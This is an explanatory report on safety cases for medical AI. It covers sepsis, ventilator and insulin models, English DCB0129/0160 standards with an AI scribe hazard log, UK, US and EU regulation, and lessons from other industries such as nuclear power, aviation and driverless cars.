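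All the evidence is also retrospective. The researchers counted safe and unsafe decisions but did not estimate what happened to patients afterward, because doing so would have raised the same statistical problem as estimating policy value. They also did not test how doctors respond to such advice. Later experiments did, including *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, which used 24 patient scenarios, and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026).

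Festor and colleagues accept that four scenarios cannot cover every hazard, and mention giving fluid to patients with heart failure as one they left out. In the doctoral thesis *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, Jia (2021) examined another sepsis model and concentrated on a different hazard, a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. The AI Clinician could also recommend such a change, because it considers only the patient's current state. None of the four scenarios would reveal this, since the old and new doses could both be within the limits.

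Jia found hazards with a method called SHARD, in which analysts ask at each step of the clinical workflow what would happen if something were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. The four scenarios cover only doses that are too low or too high. SHARD's prompts also make analysts consider timing, though they do not guarantee that analysts will find every hazard.

For retraining, Festor and colleagues used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term reward of each action directly from past cases. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) relays a warning that Q-learning may recommend dangerous treatments for the most severely ill patients. The usual treatments have consistently poor results in these patients, while a rare treatment can look good by luck. The scenarios would detect such a recommendation only if it crossed one of their thresholds. This risk is still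 relevant because the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* lists reinforcement learning among the main approaches to AI-guided fluid treatment.

### When to take a patient off a ventilator

The second study concerns extubation, the removal of a breathing tube from a patient's windpipe. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient suffers more discomfort and a higher risk of pneumonia. Jia and colleagues therefore set the safety requirement that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Nobody could test this requirement as written, because it does not specify how many hours early or late would be unacceptable.

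The model is a convolutional neural network, a type best known for analysing images. It uses 25 features, such as heart rate and ventilator settings, to predict whether the patient will be ready in the next hour. Its AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a simpler method that people can inspect directly. Four other models scored between 0.748 and 0.826.

How clear the network's advantage looks depends on the metric. In Jia's thesis, where the figures differ slightly, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) was the most accurate, at 87% compared with 86% for the network, but its AUC was only 0.77, compared with 0.94 for the network.

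The choice of patients also limits what the AUC can show about safety. According to the thesis, the researchers excluded patients who died in hospital and 249 whose extubation failed, meaning that they needed the tube again within 48 hours. After further exclusions, 2,299 admissions remained, of which 231 formed the test set. The network was therefore tested only on patients whose extubation succeeded, so its AUC does not show whether it would have warned doctors about the 249 whose extubation failed. Removing the tube too early is one of the two hazards that the requirement is meant to control.

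### Tracing a wrong prediction to its source

Jia and colleagues excluded the failed extubations because these patients count as ready in the records when doctors removed the tube, though some of them probably were not. They trained one version of the network without these patients and another with them. The two were almost equally accurate, so accuracy was little help in choosing between them.

They then picked a test patient on whom the versions disagreed. The version trained without the failed extubations predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator, which matched the record, and the other predicted that the patient was ready. To find out which training examples had caused the error, they used influence functions. These estimate how the model's error on one patient would change if a given training example counted slightly more:

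influence = −∇L(test patient)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(training example)

L is the model's error, or loss. Its gradient, ∇L, shows how the error changes as the model's parameters change. H describes how the gradient of the total training error changes around the current parameters, so multiplying by its inverse shows how far the parameters would move if the example counted more. The first ∇L then converts that movement into a change in the error on the test patient. A positive result means the example made the prediction worse. With this method, the researchers don't have to retrain the network for each example they want to check.

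Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from patients whose extubation had failed. The most influential examples from this group were more often harmful than helpful. The researchers took this as support for leaving the group out.

The evidence is thin. The analysis concerns a single test patient, and patients with failed extubations made up about a tenth of the total, so chance alone would put one or two among any 15 examples. Excluding patients with failed extubations also removes the cases that the model most needs to recognise. The researchers could instead have relabelled the hours before a failed extubation as "not ready", but some of those labels would also be wrong, because extubation can fail for reasons other than timing. The analysis was still useful because it led the researchers to examine a choice about the data that hardly affected accuracy.

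### Explanations as evidence

To check whether the network relied on sensible factors, Jia and colleagues ranked the features by their average effect on its predictions. They used DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input. The five most important features were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode, the peak pressure of each breath and the pressure that the ventilator maintains between breaths. Clinicians consider similar factors before removing a breathing tube. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no effect, which the researchers also expected. However, a model that ignores gender can still make more mistakes for one sex, so this result does not show that the model is equally accurate for men and women or across ethnic groups.

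The robustness test used counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient's data that change the model's answer. The network gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, and any score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. The smallest change the software found altered five features. One example reduced the pressure between breaths, changed the ventilator mode, recorded a successful trial of breathing without full support, and slightly altered the breathing rate and blood oxygen. This lowered the score to 0.44, which classified her as ready to come off the ventilator.

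Engineers avoid designs with a single point of failure, and Jia's thesis applies the same idea here. If one wrong reading could change the answer, a faulty sensor might lead doctors to remove the tube. The example changed five readings to get a different answer, which is reassuring, but the software may have missed a smaller combination that would also work. Jia and colleagues say that one patient is not enough to show robustness, and mark this part of their argument as incomplete.

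In two of the three published counterfactuals, the model classifies the woman as ready while she is still receiving 100% oxygen, although oxygen concentration was the second most important feature overall. Doctors would rarely remove the tube from a patient who needed that much. The examples are artificial, and the model might never be used on such a patient, but they give clinicians a specific behaviour to test that the AUC could not have revealed.

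In the safety argument, drawn in GSN, each of these results supports a different claim:

| Claim | Evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in the paper; Jia's thesis supplies some | Undeveloped |
| The choice of model balances performance and explainability | AUC of six models | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Partly supported |
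| The model performs well | AUC of 0.923 | Supported |
| The software is correct | None | Undeveloped |
| Predictions rest on clinically sensible factors | Feature ranking, literature and clinicians' opinion | Supported |
| Predictions are robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Incomplete |

The AUC supports two of these seven claims and has no bearing on the rest.

### Whether explanations can mislead

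Critics doubt that this kind of explanation belongs in a safety argument. Jia and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation made after the fact must be wrong in some respect, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use it and discard the model. Rudin recommends models that people can understand directly, which here would mean accepting logistic regression's AUC of 0.827. Whether the less transparent model's extra 0.096 justifies the loss of transparency depends on how many badly timed extubations it would prevent, and nobody has measured that.

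Jia and colleagues also cite Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who argue that explanations describe what a model does without showing that it is right to do so. They accept this criticism and say that clinicians must judge whether the model is right. The argument therefore depends on clinicians noticing when something is wrong, but explanations gave the doctors in the simulated ward little help when the AI's advice was unsafe. A developer's clinical adviser has more time than a doctor at the bedside, but may also be more willing to approve a ranking that looks familiar.

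Explanation methods are hard to check. Jia and colleagues describe two studies with different assessments of the same technique for explaining image models, which suggests that researchers have no agreed test for a good explanation. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations can contribute to a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves.

The AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski and colleagues, ranked the factors that predicted when the model would give a drug, and said that it relied mainly on sensible clinical measurements. Jeter and colleagues called this misleading. They imagined a policy that copies doctors for most patients but withdraws treatment from anyone with many other illnesses. The ranking would highlight those illnesses, which sounds clinically reasonable, even though the policy was withdrawing those patients' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they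 wanted this information because it shows what drives the model's decisions. They agreed that the ranking does not explain the advice given to an individual patient. The ranking could lead an investigator to the problem in this example, but a reasonable-looking ranking would not be good evidence that there was no problem.

### Requirements from physiology

An artificial pancreas measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and adjusts their insulin dose. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network on data from simulated patients to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. The network's typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, well below their limit of 12.

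The researchers also wrote requirements based on how the body works. For example, glucose should rise after a large meal, fall after insulin and never change by more than 40 mg/dL in five minutes. They then used formal verification, in which software tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range, including inputs that no test patient had. The network violated every requirement they checked.

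The result shows that a small average error does not guarantee sensible behaviour, though some of the failures may be due to the requirements. One formula requires the first five predictions after a dose of insulin to lie outside the normal range and the sixth to lie inside it. A network that correctly predicted steady, normal glucose would fail. Bagheri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing thresholds requires medical experts. They then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held. These later proofs are mathematically valid, but a safety case would need a clinical reason for the new limits. A larger network satisfied some properties that the small one had violated but failed one that the small one had met, so a developer would have to repeat the checks after changing the model.

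The average error has a further weakness, because only 0.11% of the simulated readings, roughly 250 out of 230,000, were dangerously low. A network could be badly wrong about nearly all of them and still have a typical error of about 3 mg/dL. A separate limit on the error for low readings would expose this, but the developers would first need many more low readings to test the network on.

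## What medical regulators and health services require

The safety arguments for the retinal system and the ventilator model were voluntary. For almost any software used in patient care, England's health service expects a safety case from both the supplier and the hospital or practice that installs it. American and European authorities mostly ask AI manufacturers for risk files and performance data instead. The FDA, the US device regulator, has requested safety cases for one kind of device, the infusion pump.

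### England's two standards

DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them. Both date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Each standard requires three main things:

- A hazard log, which records every known hazard with its causes, effects, controls and remaining risk. In its instructions to suppliers, NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the health service asks for a log that follows each hazard from detection to monitoring.
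- A clinical safety officer, who reviews the risks and signs off the system. This person must be a registered health or care professional.
- A clinical safety case report, which sets out the safety case in writing. Prose is enough, and neither standard requires a GSN diagram.

The two standards roughly follow the earlier distinction between a product and a clinical service. The manufacturer knows how its software can fail, and the hospital knows who will be using it, including overnight. Both standards apply whether or not the software legally counts as a medical device, so a sepsis alert would need two safety cases in England. American device law, by contrast, excludes some software that only supports a clinician's decision.

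Medical device manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing device risk, and many wonder why they also need to follow DCB0129, an English standard. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an official advice site, DCB0129 includes obligations that ISO 14971 does not fully cover.

NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but health bodies only have to "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created stronger powers, which took effect in July 2025 for health bodies and in February 2026 for IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use them when it revises the standards. Its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, with a report on the responses due before any revision. The 2018 versions still apply in December 2026.

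Before the consultation, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted the requirements to remain mandatory, and they consistently found current enforcement too weak. (How well organisations write these safety cases is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### One hazard in an AI note-taking tool

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, are a good test of the standards because a small mistake can matter a great deal. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to appoint a safety officer, ask for the supplier's safety case and write their own, with a hazard log. The current version of the guidance dates from March 2026, according to *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ashfords.

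NHS England lists missing and incorrect information among the hazards. This invented example shows how a general practice might log two such hazards, both involving a penicillin allergy. They need separate entries because they harm patients in different ways.

| | Omitted allergy | Invented allergy |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A patient says penicillin made her face swell, and the note leaves this out | A patient says her sister is allergic, and the note records the allergy as the patient's |
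| Possible causes | Noise, an unfamiliar accent, or a summary that drops a passing remark | The model confuses two people or loses the word "not" |
| Possible effect | Another doctor prescribes penicillin and she has a severe reaction | Doctors avoid penicillin and choose a drug that works less well |
| Supplier's control | The screen shows every mention of an allergy beside the draft note | The software cannot change the allergy list until the clinician confirms the entry |
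| Practice's control | The clinician asks about allergies and types the answer straight into the record | The clinician checks any new allergy with the patient before saving it |

The next step is to find evidence that the controls work, such as how often the tool omits an allergy that a patient has mentioned. This is more useful than the 99% word accuracy a supplier might advertise, which counts a missing "not" the same as any other missing word. By the rule of three, the supplier needs about 300 consultations that mention an allergy, with no omissions, to show that the omission rate is below 1%. Actors could record these consultations from scripts, in a range of accents.

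The practice also needs to know how often clinicians spot an omission. Suppose patients mention an unrecorded allergy 250 times a year and the tool omits 4% of these allergies, or ten. If clinicians notice eight, two go missing. If clinicians miss 58%, the share of harmful recommendations that reached the notes in the Kenyan clinics, about six go missing. NHS England requires users to review and approve every output, but it also names over-reliance as a risk, so the practice's main safeguard has a known weakness. Asking clinicians to type in allergies themselves is probably a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on proofreading.

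Once the tool is in use, an audit of the notes alone would miss this hazard, because a note that omits an allergy looks the same as the note of a patient who has none. Auditors also need the recording or a full transcript. NHS England advises buyers to ask how long the supplier keeps each kind of data, which in this case determines whether auditors can check for omissions. A practice that deletes recordings immediately to protect privacy would have to rely on clinicians and patients to report omissions.

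Finally, the safety officer has to rate the remaining risk. The guidance to the standards includes an example matrix that combines five levels of severity with five levels of likelihood to give a rating from 1 to 5. An allergic reaction that kills one patient counts as "major", the second-highest level of severity. At that level, a medium or low likelihood gives a rating of 3, which is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. The rating drops to 2 only if the likelihood is "very low", meaning negligible or nearly so.

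A practice could therefore halve the number of missing allergies without changing its rating. The matrix is too coarse to show whether a control was worth having. Two safety officers could also reasonably disagree about whether two missing allergies a year make the likelihood of a death "low" or "very low". The safety case report has to explain the choice, so a sceptical reader can at least see which assumption about clinicians the rating depends on.

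### Whether the note-taking tool is a medical device

English buyers have received conflicting information about how much further scrutiny these tools get. NHS England's guidance treats a tool that uses generative AI to summarise consultations as likely to be a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, has since taken a narrower view. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the MHRA does not regulate some products intended solely to transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review.

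For those products, the DCB standards are the main remaining safety check. NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that the submission is complete. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has opened an investigation into the use of these tools in hospitals. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (Taylor, 2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, describes the tools as a case where the technology is accelerating before people fully understand its effects on safety.

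### Fitting AI into the standards

The focus groups identified AI as a major gap in the standards, and NHS England agrees that the current versions do not deal adequately with its risks. The AMLAS healthcare guidance, described earlier, is one attempt to fill the gap. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes another, which would add evidence from explanation methods to the existing documents at five points:

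| Stage | Evidence to add |
|---|---|
| Finding hazards | Which features the model relies on overall, and signs of bias |
| Testing | Explanations of individual predictions, compared with clinical expectations |
| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations |
| Accepting the risk | A summary linking the model's reasoning to the safety argument |
| Monitoring | Whether the explanations change over time |

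The proposal is attractive because safety officers would not have to produce any new kind of document. But it relies heavily on explanations, which did little to help the doctors in the simulated intensive care ward recognise unsafe advice. Gigiu illustrates the proposal with a simulated sepsis warning system and has not tested it in a hospital.

Gigiu's diagnosis, that the standards assume software that always gives the same output for the same input and AI does not, is also only partly right. This is a problem for language models that write notes. But many clinical models, including most image classifiers, give identical answers to identical inputs once the developer stops changing them. They are hard to assure because nobody can list in advance the inputs on which they will be wrong. Explanations may help with that, but the representative test data and monitoring that AMLAS calls for address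 it more directly.

The revised standards may include little about AI. NHS England put its direct question about AI in the optional part of the consultation, which covers implementation guidance, and told respondents that changes to the requirements would probably come from a different part. In that part, respondents could propose new AI requirements only in response to a general question about what was missing.

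### The burden on small organisations

Some focus group members said that small, innovative companies find the standards especially hard to meet, and the consultation also asks how to help care organisations with few resources. A company of five engineers, for example, has to find a registered clinician with safety training. A small practice has to write a hazard log and safety case for a scribe that thousands of other practices may be using. In *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England promises example hazard logs and other tools during 2026 and 2027, which is late for early adopters. Until then, practices without the right skills can ask their integrated care board, the local NHS planning body, for help.

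NHS England has shortened its assessment form for suppliers, according to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026). The new form, in use since April 2026, also drops the rule that the named safety officer must have taken NHS Digital's own training. This makes the role easier to fill, but it removes one of the few checks on whether the officer knows how to do the job.

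The focus groups widely supported requirements that vary with risk, and one consultation question is whether low-risk products should face fewer of them. This would help the maker of an appointment reminder more than the maker of a scribe, because an allergy missing from a scribe's notes can lead to patient harm. Sharing the work looks more promising. Practices that use the same scribe and record system could share one hazard log, and each would then only have to check the entries that depend on local habits, such as who types in the allergies.

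### The UK regulator's trials and plans

The MHRA has been testing how to regulate AI devices through its AI Airlock programme, working with developers on products that existing rules handle badly. The second phase followed a pilot and ran from April 2025 to May 2026, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026). Gigiu concludes from the pilot that makers of generative AI should document how the whole system works as well as the reasons for individual outputs. The MHRA opened applications for a third phase in October 2026. This phase focuses on monitoring devices after they go on sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

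The MHRA also set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that advises the government. Its call for evidence received 761 responses, and HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents doubted that current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance. People unhappy with the rules are more likely to answer such a call, so the figure is a poor measure of general opinion. About 61% of respondents found the clinical evidence requirements insufficient, and 65% wanted more monitoring after sale. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, lists duplication and a framework built for static devices among other criticisms.

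The commission published its report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), on 10 September 2026. It wants regulation to follow a device throughout its working life rather than rely on one assessment before sale. Several of its 44 recommendations address problems described in earlier sections:

- Many AI products are now "self-declared Class I", which means that the manufacturer registers them as low risk without an outside assessment. The commission thinks some need more oversight than that.
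- Manufacturers should be able to get planned changes to a model authorised in advance.
- A product could enter use in stages, starting with hospitals that have shown they are ready for it, while the manufacturer gathers more evidence.
- Contracts should set out which risk controls belong to the manufacturer and which to the hospital, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden after installation.

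The last recommendation would make DCB0160 easier to follow, because a hospital cannot argue that a control works if nobody has agreed to operate it. The staged route would also suit a product like the sepsis alert, whose performance varied a lot between hospitals.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance did not change the law. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a 2027 consultation on classification.

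### Infusion pumps and AI devices in the United States

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid into the body at a set rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The agency traced many of the problems to faulty software, confusing controls, and mechanical or electrical failures. In some pumps, a single key press registered more than once, so a nurse who typed 10 could have set a rate of 100.

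Infusion pumps that were later recalled had reached the market under the FDA's ordinary rules. Bench tests can show that a pump accurately delivers the programmed rate, but a pump that passes can still deliver ten times the intended dose if the programmed rate is wrong. In 2010 the FDA proposed that manufacturers submit a safety case with each application for a new or changed pump, and it confirmed the request in its guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). In a safety case, the manufacturer makes claims about the pump's safety, links them to evidence and covers several kinds of hazard, including software faults and user mistakes. FDA guidance is not legally binding, so a company may propose another approach, but it must persuade the reviewer that the alternative is adequate.

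The FDA does not ask for a safety case in its guidance on AI devices. Most AI devices reach the American market because the manufacturer has shown that they are about as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. The manufacturer can show this without any explicit argument about the hospital where staff will use the device. It does not always need a clinical study either, as the recall records showed.

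The FDA's main tool for regulating AI software over its life cycle is the predetermined change control plan, which it described in final guidance in December 2024. A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test each one, and how they could affect benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The maker of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if sensitivity has not fallen in any major group of patients. Such plans partly address the problem of software changing faster than trials can evaluate it, but they do not address how staff will respond to the new version's errors.

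In January 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance on AI devices. It asks manufacturers for a risk assessment, descriptions of the model and its data, test results for different groups of patients, and an account of how people will use the output. It also encourages them to plan for monitoring after sale. A manufacturer who followed the draft would have most of the evidence for a safety case but would not have to combine it into one argument.

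### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must run a risk management process throughout a device's life and show that the remaining risks are acceptable weighed against the benefits. It must also carry out a clinical evaluation, which for software usually means showing that the output is linked to the patient's condition, that the software computes it correctly, and that it helps in practice with the intended patients. Most diagnostic software also needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the manufacturer's files before sale.

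Under the regulation, manufacturers must first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. By that standard, telling doctors to proofread every note is the weakest control for the allergy hazard, and a manufacturer would have to explain why it could not remove the hazard through design. European rules also matter in England because NHS England accepts a valid European CE mark in place of the British one until June 2028.

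The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. The provider must manage risks, use suitable and representative data, keep technical records, and state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. This resembles Pai's method for the taxiing aircraft, in which the hazard determines the score, but the Act doesn't specify how to derive a threshold from a hazard. The Act also names automation bias and requires a design that helps the people overseeing the system stay aware of it. Hospitals must assign competent people to oversee the system and must monitor it in use.

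Most of these duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the start date for high-risk systems listed in the Act itself to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The list includes software that classifies emergency calls, so this date would probably apply to a product like the Copenhagen cardiac arrest model. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices, the date is August 2028. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026.

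The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were largely cosmetic and only delayed the problem, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. For medical AI, many of these demands overlap with the device regulation, which already requires risk management and monitoring. The delay gives manufacturers time to combine their documentation for the two laws, but hospitals will wait until 2028 for the full duties on data and human oversight to apply.

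### Where the rules require an argument

| Rules | Who must comply | Written safety argument | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 (England) | Manufacturers of health IT | Yes | Hazard log, tests of controls |
| DCB0160 (England) | Organisations using health IT | Yes | Hazard log, local checks, monitoring |
| UK device regulations | Device manufacturers | No | Risk file, clinical evaluation |
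| FDA infusion pump guidance | Pump manufacturers | Yes, as a recommendation | Tests and analyses for each hazard |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Device manufacturers | No | Risk file, performance data, change plan |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device manufacturers | No | Risk file, clinical evaluation, monitoring |
| EU AI Act, from 2027 and 2028 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | No | Risk file, data records, declared accuracy |

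A European manufacturer could fairly say that its files amount to an argument, because it has to show how the device meets each legal requirement, cite the evidence, and justify its judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks. A good notified body will challenge weak steps in that reasoning, much as a reader of a safety case would.

The European files have no part for the hospital to write. They go mainly to the notified body and the authorities, and they support a claim about the device in its intended use rather than at a particular hospital. DCB0160 requires the hospital to argue that the system is safe with its own staff, software and routines. The retinal screening in Thailand and the first sepsis model went wrong because of local conditions like these. But the person who signs an English safety case works for the organisation that wrote it, and the focus groups doubted that anyone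 reliably checks whether it exists. England has no system for reviewing these local safety cases that is comparable to Europe's outside review of most diagnostic AI.

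## Safety cases in driving, aviation and other industries

The safety case comes from industries in which one accident can kill hundreds of people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Britain had few nuclear plants and they differed from one another, so regulators could not wait for accident statistics or write one detailed rulebook for all, and each operator had to explain why its own plant was safe.

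The turning point was an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988. The night shift started a pump whose safety valve had been removed for maintenance. The workers did not know it was missing because the valve's paperwork was separate from the pump's. Gas condensate leaked past a loosely fitted metal plate covering the opening and exploded. The firewalls, which could resist fire but not blast, gave way. The pumps that should have sprayed the platform with water were on manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach them. The disaster killed 167 people.

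Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform fire, reported in 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the fire, and Cullen thought such visits too superficial to test how a company managed safety. The existing rules mostly prescribed equipment, and an operator could follow them without working out how a missing valve, a weak wall and a disabled pump might combine. Cullen recommended that the operator of every installation submit a safety case covering the major hazards, how the operator managed them and how the crew could escape. Regulations followed in 1992. Britain's railways adopted safety cases in 1994, when privatisation put the tracks and trains under separate companies and each needed to show how it would control risks that involved both.

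### Why aircraft software takes another route

Makers of airliner software usually follow a standard, DO-178C, rather than write a safety case. American and European regulators accept the standard, published in 2011, as a way of showing that software is fit to fly. Engineers first assess how a software failure would affect the aircraft, and the severity of that effect determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

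| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Typical objectives are that developers can trace every piece of code to a requirement and that the tests exercise all of the code. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. None of the objectives is a failure rate because, as Butler and Finelli calculated, nobody could test software long enough to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

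Airliners have an excellent safety record under this system, which counts against the view that safety requires a written argument. An advocate of safety cases can reply that the standard contains an implicit argument, which C. Michael Holloway of NASA has written out. Feakins and colleagues argue more generally that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step in showing that they are safe.

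The method suits code that people write from requirements. A neural network has millions of learned parameters, and nobody can trace any of them to a requirement. Processing a single image may run nearly all of the network's code, so full test coverage is easy to achieve and proves little.

Meeting the objectives also does not make a system safe if its requirements are wrong. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people after flight control software, following its specification, pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. In terms of the earlier formula for expected harm, Boeing underestimated *u*, the probability that nobody catches an error in time.

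According to Bloomfield and colleagues, regulators and standards bodies increasingly respond to new technology by setting high-level objectives and leaving developers to show how they meet them. Their examples include the American standard UL 4600 and the British specification PAS 1881, both on automated vehicles.

### What driverless cars have to show

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. A company that follows it writes a safety case covering the whole vehicle, its support (including maintenance and software updates) and the behaviour of people nearby. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls to consider and calls for an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate.

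Its most useful idea for medicine is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a limit attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim may be false and someone has to re-examine the argument. A hospital might claim that nurses respond to nine in ten sepsis alerts within 15 minutes. It could test that claim every week using the alert log, which it could not do with an AUC. These regular checks also partly address the complaint that safety cases are static documents.

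Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have a named company that answers for how it drives, and a person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how the car drives itself. Companies can commit an offence by withholding safety information or giving false information. The Act leaves the detailed evidence requirements to regulations, but the Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

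A "careful and competent" driver is a stricter benchmark than an average one. Average crash rates include crashes by drivers who were drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, so a car could beat the average and still drive worse than an attentive person.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, published its approach to a safety case in 2023. The top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The supporting argument covers three layers of hazards: faults in the hardware and software, the way the car drives, and events during the service, such as a passenger's behaviour. Waymo judges each new software release against criteria for these layers. Some are performance metrics, and one of its benchmarks is a model of a human driver who is always sober and watching the road. Waymo (2026) describes a formal safety review before deployment and points readers to its acceptance criteria.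 The method and criteria are public, but outsiders need the evidence behind each release to check whether it meets the criteria.

### From a missed stop sign to a detection requirement

In the AMLAS example described earlier, Paterson and colleagues derive the requirements for a stop sign detector by starting with a car that misses a stop sign and drives into a junction. They first ask how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing that limit by the number of stop signs in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. With invented figures, if the limit is one missed sign in 10,000 miles and the car passes 200 signs every 1,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 2,000.

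The next step is to convert the requirement for signs into one for camera frames. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the requirement depends on how many detections the car's decision software needs before it brakes. The necessary distance depends on the car's speed and on its braking in bad road conditions. In the published example, the detector must find any stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

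The word "any" matters here because a detector can score well across all frames and still never detect one of the signs. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. A camera taking 30 frames a second would capture the sign about 180 times, and missing it in nine of those frames, for a score of 95%, would probably be harmless. But if a tester pools the frames from all the signs, a detector that finds 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also scores 95%, even though it misses signs 100 times as often as the invented limit allows.

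The limit on false detections, under 1% of frames, also depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, it would permit a false detection every three or four seconds, which is acceptable only if the decision software ignores isolated detections. An advertising board that resembles a stop sign could cause false detections in many frames in a row, and the car might then brake sharply with traffic behind it.

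Burton similarly argues that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Engineers must specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden the person may be, and how many times in a row the car can miss the person before it does something unsafe. A limit on consecutive misses is often more relevant to safety than an average.

The detector must also work in bad conditions. Paterson and colleagues list grades of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, which give 1,728 combinations. Few test sets will contain enough examples of each combination, so developers have to decide which ones are most dangerous.

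Even a well-made requirement applies only where its assumptions hold. A car braking gently, at three metres per second squared, can stop within 80 metres from about 49 miles an hour, but needs about 140 metres from 65 miles an hour. A company that takes its cars from city streets onto freeways therefore has to derive the requirement again, however well the detector has performed in the city.

### Waymo's record and the closed lanes

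Waymo has the largest record of any driverless fleet in the United States. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The percentages and the numbers of crashes avoided come from Waymo, and the last two columns are calculated from them, with some rounding.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
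|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 | 94 | 7 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 | 65 | 9 |

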